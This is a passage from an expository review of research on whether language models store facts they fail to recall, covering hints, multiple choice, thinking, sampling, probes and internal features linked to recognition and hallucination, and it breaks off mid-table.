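If a model named the right country for 60% of people, and guessing from names worked for 48%, it would know the country for about 23%. If it named the right continent for 83%, and guessing worked for 77%, it would know the continent for about 26%. Its accuracy would be 23 points higher for continents than for countries, but the share of answers it knew would be only about 3 points higher.

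By this standard, the evidence from dates is much stronger than the evidence from places. It is hard to guess a birth year from a name. Knowing about the person's career helps more, but even if it always narrowed the birth year to five equally likely options, guessing would succeed only 20% of the time. Ministral had the right year in 75% of its date answers, so after the correction, the estimated share of questions for which it knew the year would still be about 68%. The 20% is an assumption, and the true rate would have to be measured, but it would have to be far higher for guessing to explain the result.

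Months would make an even better test, because a person's career gives no clue to them. Among answers with the right year but the wrong day, guessing would give the right month about one time in twelve. A much higher share would show that the model had retained part of the date itself, as Gemma seems to have retained the month of David Lean's death, April.

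## Evidence from hints, multiple choice and longer thinking

A model that gives the right year for Mark Bils's birth but the wrong day may never have stored the day during training, or it may have stored the day and failed to produce it. A missing fact has to come from more training text or a search, while a better prompt or more time to think might bring out a stored one. We can't distinguish the two cases with an ordinary question, because the model gives a wrong date in both.

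Researchers therefore make the question easier by adding context, answer options or a hint, or by letting the model think for longer, and check whether it then answers correctly. But almost any such help also makes the answer easier to guess.

### Ten questions about each fact

The test that Calderon and colleagues built covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things in the order in which the source text mentions them. One of their examples is the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where Oasis played its first gig. Ten questions go with each fact:

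- Two supply the source text up to the point just before the answer, typically about 100 words. One asks the model to continue the text, and the other ends with a question.
- Four are ordinary questions without context. Two ask where Oasis played its first gig, in different words, and two reverse this and ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the ordinary questions, each with three plausible wrong options.

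Thirteen models answered every question eight times without thinking and eight times with thinking, which means writing out intermediate text before the answer. As defined earlier, a model encodes a fact if most of its gradable answers are correct on at least one of the two questions with source text, and knows it only if most are correct on each of the four ordinary questions.

The encoding test leaves out thinking, because a model that thinks might work out a fact it never stored. Knowing can happen with or without thinking, which gives five profiles:

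| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | either |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

The remaining combination, in which a model knows a fact without thinking but doesn't encode it, occurred in fewer than 0.5% of cases. The encoding test therefore rarely misses a fact that a model can readily recall.

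### How much the strongest models store

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% without thinking (the paper later gives 26% to 34%) and 11% to 12% with it. So most of their errors were on facts that had passed the encoding test. Among the open Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures without thinking reached 40%. Larger models seem to store many more facts without getting correspondingly better at recalling them.

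Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one question out of two, but as known only if it passes four out of four. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each question would encode 96% of facts but know only 41%. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the actual effect is smaller. Calderon and colleagues also found that rewording alone made no significant difference. A gap remains even when the direction of the question is fixed. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the questions followed the order of the source text.

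The models may also have guessed some answers, because a hundred words of biography may narrow down a missing detail considerably. The researchers had a model screen out facts that seemed guessable. Gemma 3 1B also failed the encoding test on 85% of facts despite seeing the same context, so the context alone doesn't reveal most answers. But a larger model may guess better, and a comparison group of facts that the models can't have read would make the 95% to 98% figure more reliable.

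### Rare facts and reversed questions

Rarity reduced recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Much of the strongest models' poor accuracy on rare facts may therefore be a failure to recall them, though researchers have usually explained it as a failure to learn them.

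Models that have learned "A is B" also often can't name A when given B, a failure known as the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts when the question reversed the order of the source text, nine percentage points less than when it kept the original order. In multiple choice, however, the reversed questions were no harder, and for nine of the thirteen models they were easier.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the link in both directions but can't always retrieve it in reverse. But a model that sees Oasis among four bands can check where each band played its first gig, which turns the reversed question back into one in the original order. It could therefore pick the right band without having learned any link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

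### Why thinking helps with simple facts

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but didn't otherwise know, and at most 20% of the facts they didn't encode. Questions such as where Oasis first played need no chain of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mostly helps a model find what it has stored. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest, adding 20 points for rare facts in Gemini 3 Pro and 11 for popular ones.

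Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tried to find out how this works. They used three models that can answer with thinking on or off, so that the stored knowledge was the same in both modes. Their main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a question that a model gets right on a fraction $p$ of independent draws,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

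An answer with a 2% chance on each draw will appear at least once in 100 draws 87% of the time. Thinking raised pass@k, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in k draws, in all three models even at 100 draws, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Thinking therefore produced correct answers that were very rare without it, although more draws also allow more lucky guesses.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the text of Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one question set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy helped less, so the extra computation itself seems to matter, although very long filler made results worse. For example, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but gave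 the correct year, 2018, with long filler or real thinking.

The content of the thinking matters too. The researchers took the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the gain from thinking. For example, Gemini couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the first nine. Some of these facts may help by narrowing down the answer rather than by reminding the model of it, since a list of nine kings rules out nine wrong names.

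Recalling related facts can also mislead a model. On one question set, 71% of final answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, compared with 32% when at least one was false. Harder questions account for much of this difference, but a smaller gap remained between answers to the same question.

Models may not yet use thinking well to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on trivia with and without an instruction to think step by step. They found that the models' default thinking is not the best they can do for recall, and that further training can improve it.

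### Words a model recognizes but cannot produce

A person with a word on the tip of their tongue can't say it but can often recognize it and guess its first letter. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models show the same pattern. They gave six open models 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word that matched each one. They first used one of the six, Qwen2.5-72B, to reword the definitions so that memorized dictionary entries wouldn't help.

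A model failed on a word if it missed it in all 21 attempts, one with greedy decoding and 20 sampled at temperature 1. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones. These failures don't prove that a model can never get a word right, because a model with a 10% chance of getting it on each sample would still miss it in all 20 samples 12% of the time.

The models then tried to pick each missed word from four options, shown in four different orders. The researchers counted a word as recognized if the model chose it in at least three of the four orders, and as unrecognized if the model chose it in at most one. Recognized words outnumbered unrecognized ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. In a 2016 experiment that the researchers cite, people picked the right option for only 34% of the answers they had failed to recall, where guessing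 would give 25%. This difference is one reason Xia and colleagues don't say that models have tip-of-the-tongue states.

A model might also pass by choosing whichever option best fits the definition. To test for this, the researchers replaced the right word with a decoy that fitted the definition fairly well. Models chose the decoy 28% to 41% of the time, and chose the right word, when it was offered, 48 to 61 percentage points more often. Because the right word also fits the definition better, this margin is only an upper limit on how much they knew about the word itself. When the wrong options were harder and models also had to define the word correctly, the ratio in four of the models fell from 10:1 to 3.9:1 in English and from 4.3:1 to 1.7:1 in Chinese.

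### What a first letter can bring out

Because of these doubts about multiple choice, Xia and colleagues rely mainly on a hint. After the 21 misses, they told the model the first letter of the word, or the first character if the word was Chinese, and drew 20 more answers. In a matched retry, they drew 20 answers without the hint.

| After 21 misses | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
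|---|---|---|
| Retry without a hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct hint therefore added 50 points in English and 30 in Chinese. With it, models also produced about half of the English words they had failed to recognize in the multiple-choice test, so failing that test is poor evidence that a model lacks a word.

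In the clearest case, researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B a definition: the belief that a country should run its foreign affairs without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" all 21 times. It picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order, and when given the first letter, *u*, it produced the word in 20 samples out of 20. It never produced the word without the letter or with a wrong one. When the researchers rejected its answer and let it say either that the word was on the tip of its tongue or that it didn't know the word, it said it didn't know.

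The model might have retrieved a stored association between this definition and the word, or it might have searched among words beginning with *u* for one that fitted, which the researchers call constrained search. To see how constrained search could work, suppose that without the hint the model gives "unilateralism" a probability of 0.5%, and all words beginning with *u* a total of 1%. Twenty draws will then miss the word about 90% of the time. If the hint only excludes words with other initials, the word's probability rises to 50%, and twenty draws will almost certainly include it.

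Xia and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by giving hints for words other than the right answer. Models almost never produced an invented word that matched the definition when given its first letter. That result fits either explanation, since a search through real words wouldn't find an invented one. In English, when the hint was the first letter of a real but wrong word, four models produced that word less than half as often as they produced the right one, but the right word also fitted the definition better.

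The most informative comparison used only wrong words that fitted the definition about as well as the right ones. In English, the hint still brought out the right word 29 points more often than the wrong one, which is harder to explain by constrained search. But this result is based on 44 definitions, with a margin of error of about 20 points, and the difference in Chinese was close to zero. Words that fit equally well may also differ in how often they occur with the definition in the training text. The researchers therefore leave the question open.

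In a version of this test for birthdays, a hint could raise the score of a model that has no stored knowledge of the date. Telling such a model that Bils was born in December would raise its chance of giving the right day at least once in 20 random guesses from 5% to 48%. A fair test would have to give the same hint about people whose birthdays the model can't have seen, or require the right day in most of the samples.

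It's also unclear whether the result for words carries over to facts. When Xia and colleagues tried the hint on 300 capitals, chemical elements and two-digit multiplications, it brought out only 2.0% of the answers that had been recognized but not produced, compared with 1.3% for a wrong hint. The multiplications make this a poor comparison, because a model has to calculate the product, and being given the first digit doesn't help much.

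### The first token of an answer

Another test of hints, on ordinary factual questions, got a very different result. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let it finish. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors made by each of 16 open models. Starting with a random token instead lowered accuracy.

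The hint is often longer than one letter, since a token can cover several characters. It also reveals part of the answer. Sok and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics but can guess Paris after seeing a "P". Starting a birth date with "December" would reveal the month.

To control for this, they paired questions that had the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They chose pairs for which the model had rated the two tokens about equally likely and neither was among its top candidates. Models completed the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information about the answer beyond the hint, though in many cases not much.

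Thinking was also more likely to correct the errors that the hint had corrected. When Llama 3.1 8B answered with thinking, at least one of 16 sampled answers was right for 77% of the errors the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. This implies roughly 43% for the errors the hint had not corrected. Hints and thinking therefore tend to help with the same facts, as expected if the model has partly learned those facts. Some of the overlap could also occur because some answers are easier to guess.

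This method needs the correct answer, so it can't improve a deployed model. The researchers also had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the completion it was most confident in. That helped little, because the model was usually more confident in the completion that began with its own wrong first character than in the one that began with the correct character.

### Right answers that sampling never finds

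Even a very large number of samples can miss a fact about which a model has some information. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured knowledge by ranking. For each question they collected up to 1,000 sampled answers and calculated the share of pairs, one correct and one wrong, in which a score put the correct answer higher:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all correct–wrong pairs}}$$

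"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" compares scores based on a model's token probabilities with the score from a probe trained to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. It rates each score by $K$, the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. The paper says a model has hidden knowledge if the probe's $K$ is higher than that of any score based on the model's output. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best other score, with a gap of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma at the extremes.

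For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, compared with 0.01 for "Volvo" and almost zero for "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer to the samples, the probe ranked it first on 9% of questions, although the model had never produced it. They take this as evidence that a model can know an answer perfectly and still almost never give it.

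That conclusion may be too strong. The probe was trained on correct greedy answers and wrong answers sampled at high temperature, so its scores may partly reflect how well formed an answer looks. The added answer may also have stood out because it was the only one on the list that the model hadn't written. Still, if even part of the 9% is real, repeated sampling will overestimate how many facts the model lacks.

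Training provides evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for correct short answers given without thinking. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in training, so the models couldn't have learned the test answers from it. Accuracy still rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level. On one question set, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46%.

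The gains depended on how often a model had given the right answer before this training. Training corrected about 84% of the errors on questions where at least 65 of 128 earlier samples were right, and about 52% where 9 to 16 were right. Where none was right, it corrected 6% to 13%. Most of the improvement came from making rare correct answers more common. The corrections on questions with no right samples could include facts the model had stored, but also lucky guesses, particularly if the training taught the models to guess better. On the harder questions in SimpleQA, training brought no meaningful gain.

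### Confidence does not show whether a fact is stored

A model that could tell stored facts from missing ones could use that to decide when to keep thinking and when to abstain. Before each model tried to name a word, Xia and colleagues asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was of picking that word from four options. The ratings predicted whether the model would produce the word no better than chance. Ratings from a more careful request reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.59, where 0.50 is chance.

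Signals computed from the model predicted failure better than its ratings did. The entropy of its 20 sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81, and the probability it assigned to its own answer being true had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ratings were about recognition and the model gave them before answering. But when the researchers asked the same recognition question in yes-or-no form, the probability of "Yes" also predicted failure somewhat better than the ratings, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.70.

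None of these signals reliably showed which kind of failure had occurred. Entropy scored only 0.46 to 0.66 at separating recognized words from unrecognized ones among the failures. Models that reported a word was on the tip of their tongue were also no more likely to recognize it than models that reported not knowing it. High uncertainty can therefore indicate that a detail is probably wrong, but not whether a hint or more thinking would produce the right one.

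### Missing or out of reach?

Aijaz and colleagues tested models on 791,060 facts about Arab culture, and the models failed on most of them. The researchers conclude that the unknown facts are missing from the models, for two reasons. None of eight sampled answers was correct for 91% to 98% of those facts, and a probe could distinguish known from unknown facts before the model answered.

Neither reason is enough to show that the facts are missing. If a model gives the right answer on 5% of draws, eight draws will miss it 66% of the time. The English words in Xia and colleagues' test had been missed 21 times, yet most were recalled when a single letter was given as a hint. The probe shows that a model's internal state differs when it is going to fail, but that could be true whether the fact is missing or hard to recall. Aijaz and colleagues allow that the failure may lie in extraction but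 argue that this makes no practical difference, though it would to someone who could supply a better prompt.

They may nevertheless be right about most of their facts, because their study differs from that of Calderon and colleagues in almost every respect:

| | Calderon and colleagues | Aijaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2,150 relatively prominent facts from Wikipedia | 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia |
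| Models | 13, from Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters |
| Test of storage | source text up to the answer | none beyond the ordinary question |
| Multiple choice | yes | no |
| Main result | the strongest models encode 95–98% | 67–93% unknown |

Gemma 3 27B failed to encode 23% of even the prominent facts, and smaller Gemma 3 models failed on more. Open models of similar size probably lack a much larger share of obscure facts about Arab culture. The high encoding rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 therefore don't contradict Aijaz and colleagues, who tested neither model.

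The gain from thinking gives a rough estimate of how many unknown facts a model had encoded. When Gemma-4-12B thought before answering, the share of Arabic facts it knew rose from 6.5% to 9.0%, a net gain of about 3% of the facts it hadn't known. In Calderon and colleagues' test, thinking recovered at least 40% of the facts that models had encoded but didn't know without thinking. If thinking worked equally well for Gemma, the model had encoded at most about 7% of the facts it hadn't known.

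The 40% comes from stronger models, so it may be too high for Gemma, and the net gain doesn't show how many facts thinking made the model lose. But even if thinking recovered only 10% of stored facts, about 73% of the facts that Gemma didn't know would still be missing. The evidence suggests that when the strongest models miss a prominent fact, they have usually stored it but fail to recall it, while smaller open models never stored most of these obscure facts.

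One experiment could settle whether the unknown facts in Aijaz and colleagues' study are stored in the models or missing. Aijaz and colleagues already have the sentence in the Arabic article that states each fact. Researchers could give the same five models the article up to the answer and measure how often the models complete the sentence correctly. Similar articles published after the models' training ended would serve as a control, showing how often context alone is enough for a correct guess. If the models completed 30% of the unknown facts and 5% of the control facts, correcting for guessing would put the stored share at about 26%. If the two rates were the same, the facts would probably be missing.

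## Evidence from inside the model

The evidence so far has come from models' answers. With an open model, researchers can also read the activations behind an answer, and change them to see how the answer changes. This lets them check whether anything inside the model differs when it is about to invent a detail. Results suggest that activations are a fairly good guide to whether a model knows a subject, but a much poorer guide to whether it knows the detail someone has asked for.

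### How a model recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token has its own list of numbers, called a hidden state, which every layer updates in two ways. Attention copies information from earlier tokens, using many small units called attention heads. A second component in each layer then processes each token separately, and researchers think these second components store most of a model's factual knowledge. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state in the top layer.

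Take the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Drawing on a 2023 study by Geva and others, Cheang and colleagues describe three steps that lead to the right answer:

1. The early layers enrich the hidden state of "Obama" with information about Barack Obama.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries that information to the last token, "of".
3. The upper layers extract the attribute the prompt calls for, and the model predicts "Honolulu".

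In these models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In this prompt, the name comes before the words that specify the fact, so the hidden state of "Obama" is the same whether those words concern his birthplace or his birthday. A signal at that point can reflect how well the model knows Obama in general, but not whether it knows a particular detail.

### Signals that a model recognizes a name

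In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in two sizes of Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if a model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if the model got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

They then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Many of these directions, or features, correspond to a recognizable concept. For each feature, the researchers took the share of known entities on which it was active, $f^{\text{known}}$, and subtracted the share for unknown ones:

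$$s=f^{\text{known}}-f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. One was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on invented ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

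The researchers also tested whether these features affect what a model does. They asked the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the unknown-entity feature to its hidden states, it declined to answer almost every time. When they altered its weights so that it could no longer use that feature, it declined much less often. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

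The added features were about twice as large as the hidden states, so adding them shows what they can do rather than what they normally do. Removing the direction is better evidence about normal behaviour because it adds nothing artificial. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that the attention heads that fetch attributes during recall attended more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature weakened this attention even for known names. Recognition therefore seems to affect how strongly a model draws on what it has stored about a subject, as well as whether it answers.

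But the model's reports didn't reflect this signal well. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "Yes" even for entities it didn't know.

The researchers found another feature that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. They measured it after the whole question, so it could reflect doubt about the specific detail being asked for. But the questions covered both known and unknown entities, so the feature may predict errors partly because it reflects whether the model recognizes the subject. The researchers had also discarded entities that fell between known and unknown, so they can't tell from these results whether recognition is all-or-nothing or comes in degrees.

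### A familiar name with an unknown detail

Researchers have traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. In a conversation, features that lead the model to decline to answer seem to be active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the model recognizes the name, features for known entities suppress both groups, and the model answers.

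When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. It answered "Basketball" when they asked the same about Michael Jordan. They then activated the known-entity features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport.

A familiar name can also suppress the refusal when the model doesn't know the detail. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

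The known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. It seems to have answered because it recognized the name, and to have guessed a paper that fitted what it knew about him. Like the dates ChatGPT gave for Mark Bils, the answer is roughly right about the subject and wrong about the detail.

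This example also suggests how partial recognition could lead to a fully confident answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that recognition runs from 0 to 1 and that the model answers whenever recognition is above 0.3. The model would then answer questions about a name recognized at 0.4 as well as one recognized at 1, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording which was which.

The evidence for this mechanism comes from a handful of prompts, and most of the changes the researchers made were much larger than the activations that occur naturally. Some of the changes also didn't work as expected. For instance, activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

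Tests of refusals across several models fit this account only in part. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that models often declined to describe little-known names and almost never did so for well-known ones. But some of the models wrote a confident biography for every name. Refusals are therefore useful evidence of what a model recognizes only if the model sometimes refuses.

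### Recognized athletes, wrong details

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both recognition and accuracy on the same names. The study tested four Polish models from the Bielik family on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones in each category. The models had to describe each in one sentence.

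For the athletes, the study compared two measures. The first was how well a probe could tell famous names from invented ones, and the second was how many famous athletes the models described correctly. An athlete counted only if all five sampled descriptions were correct. The strict grader rejected any error, while the lenient one tolerated omissions and answers that were cut short.

| Model size | AUROC, famous or invented | Fully correct, strict | Fully correct, lenient |
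|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, although the model described few of the famous ones reliably. Small models often identified the athlete correctly but then made up an achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

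With only 84 names and dozens of layers to choose from, a probe can score well by luck. Brzezinka checked for this by shuffling the labels and choosing the best layer again each time. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores was 0.72 to 0.74, far below the scores with the correct labels. Odd features of the invented names can't explain the result either, because the activations separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well.

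Recognition didn't require a trained probe. The study also measured how concentrated a model's activity was. If neuron $i$ in a layer has activation $a_i$, its share of the activity is

$$p_i=\frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The sum of the squared shares, $\sum_i p_i^2$, is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and $1/n$ if $n$ neurons share it equally. For each model, either this measure or the entropy of the shares separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Famous names tended to produce more concentrated activity.

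Among the famous athletes, neither method reliably separated those a model described correctly from those it got wrong. The highest probe score with enough data to take seriously was 0.93, in the largest model, but the group that model got wrong contained only nine athletes. In the smallest model, one version of the comparison had nearly equal groups, and the probe scored 0.58. A probe had scored 0.68 on one shuffled set of labels.

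Sampling five answers and measuring their semantic entropy seemed to predict correctness better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. But this score covers all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, and a measure could do well on that set just by separating famous names from the rest. The score therefore isn't comparable with those for famous athletes alone.

The averages are more informative about partial knowledge. In the smallest model, semantic entropy averaged 0.91 for famous athletes and 1.42 for invented ones. The largest model averaged 0.26 for the famous athletes. If the study used natural logarithms, the maximum for five answers is 1.61. The smallest model described few of the famous athletes reliably, and its average uncertainty about them was moderate. This fits the claim that partial knowledge brings moderate uncertainty, but a mix of very high and very low values could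 give the same average.

None of this had much effect on whether the models expressed doubt. Across 2,520 responses about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models declined to answer twice and hedged once.

### Real names, invented names and specific answers

Srinivas and colleagues also looked for a signal of how detailed the model's answer would be. This matters for partial knowledge because a model that could connect the signal with its recognition of a subject might give a general answer when the subject is unfamiliar.

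The researchers used eight relations, including where a person was born and who owns a product. For each real subject, another model generated made-up names that suggested a similar background, such as Australian-sounding names for an Australian cyclist. The researchers then counted how often samples of the real and made-up names appeared in the Pile, the text on which the Pythia models trained. Depending on the relation, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median made-up name at most twice.

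One probe used the hidden state at the end of a name to predict whether the name was real. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters and lower in smaller ones. The signal was strongest just before the middle layers, roughly where Ferrando and colleagues found their recognition features.

This probe detects whether the model has encountered a name, not whether it has learned a fact about that person. As with the probe that Aijaz and colleagues used to separate known from unknown facts, we can infer little from a high score about the cases in between.

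A second probe read the hidden state just before the answer and predicted whether the answer would be specific, such as "Victoria", or generic, such as "a region in Australia". It did no better than chance in early layers but much better in later ones. Some of this improvement is expected because the hidden state at the top of the network determines the next token, so the probe's success there doesn't show that the level of detail was set in advance.

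For invented names, the models favoured specific answers even when a correct general one was available, except for the smallest models, which favoured general answers. The researchers compared answers by their average loss, the same measure used in training, where a lower value means the model favours that answer. More context about the subject strengthened the preference for specific answers.

The wording of the generic answers may partly explain the result. They included phrases such as "his hometown" and "his birthplace", but hardly anyone would write that a cyclist "was born in his birthplace". A model could assign such a sentence a low probability because it is odd rather than because it is general. Comparing "Australia" with the name of a wrong Australian city would be a fairer test.

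Pythia is also an old model family, released in 2023, and its models weren't trained to converse or to decline questions. The Pythia results show that a model can encode familiarity without using it to choose a safer answer, but they leave open whether later training could connect the two. Fine-tuning by Ellinger and Groh did make models give coarser answers when they were less confident.

### Why some questions invite a guess

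Whether a model declines to answer depends on more than recognition. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The only good response was to decline, and how often the models did so depended strongly on the relation.

The researchers expected more guessing on relations that a model represents in a simple, regular way. To measure this, they took real examples of each relation and fitted one formula that predicts the answer's hidden state, $\mathbf{o}$, from the subject's, $\mathbf{s}$:

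$$\hat{\mathbf{o}}=W\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ are the same for every subject. If the formula works well on new examples, the relation is close to linear. A model might then apply the same pattern to a subject that was not in its training data and produce a plausible answer.

In all four models, more linear relations tended to have higher rates of invented answers, with correlation coefficients from 0.58 to 0.84. Linearity therefore accounted for between about a third and 70% of the variation in that rate among relations. The country of a landmark was among the most linear relations, and one model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. The chief executive of a company was among the less linear ones.

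The number of plausible answers could explain some of this. There are only 88 constellations, so "Scorpius" is an easy guess for an invented star, whereas a company's chief executive could have almost any name. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped to predict guessing after they controlled for simple measures of this kind, but they don't claim that linearity causes the guesses. A model can be equally unfamiliar with two subjects yet much more likely to invent an answer about one of them because of the kind of detail requested.

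### What a probe responds to

A probe learns whatever pattern best separates its training examples, and that pattern may have little to do with knowledge. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions with and without retrieved documents and plotted its hidden states in two dimensions. The states grouped clearly by whether the prompt contained documents, but not by whether the answer was right. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in a hidden state, so a probe might still find a difference between right and wrong answers. But a probe trained on this data could easily detect the presence of documents instead.

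Wang and colleagues propose a signal that they expect to depend less on such features. They calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to make it more certain of its answer, and compare the complexity of that change with the complexity of the hidden states. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method had an AUROC of 0.89 for predicting whether the model could answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 0.79 for the best earlier method they tried.

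A good score on one set of questions may not carry over to others. *PARALLAX* (2026) retested several detectors that use internal states, and five performed close to chance on every set. Two performed consistently well, with an average AUROC of 0.88 across twelve models on one benchmark. But on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, one of them reached only 0.73.

### Wrong answers that use the recall pathway

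If activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, they should not reveal errors that also draw on that knowledge. Cheang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They asked 12,293 questions about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and took each model's greedy answer.

They sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject. To do this, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how far the model's predictions changed. If $P$ is the probability distribution before blocking, $Q$ is the distribution afterwards and $M$ is the average of the two, the change is

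$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

This is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap at all. Suppose a model is choosing between two cities. If blocking cuts the probability of Chicago from 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.53, but if the probability falls only from 50% to 40%, the divergence is less than 0.01.

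Errors with a divergence above the average for correct answers counted as associated hallucinations, which depend on a strong learned link with the subject. The rest counted as unassociated hallucinations, which draw little on the subject. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Corrupting the hidden states at each layer showed that the same steps mattered for both. By layer 25, the last-token hidden states for different questions had diverged widely from one another in both groups, presumably because each contained information about its own subject. The states for unassociated errors stayed more alike. The model's predictions were also concentrated on a few tokens for correct answers and associated errors, but more spread out for unassociated errors.

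The researchers then measured how well different signals separated each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
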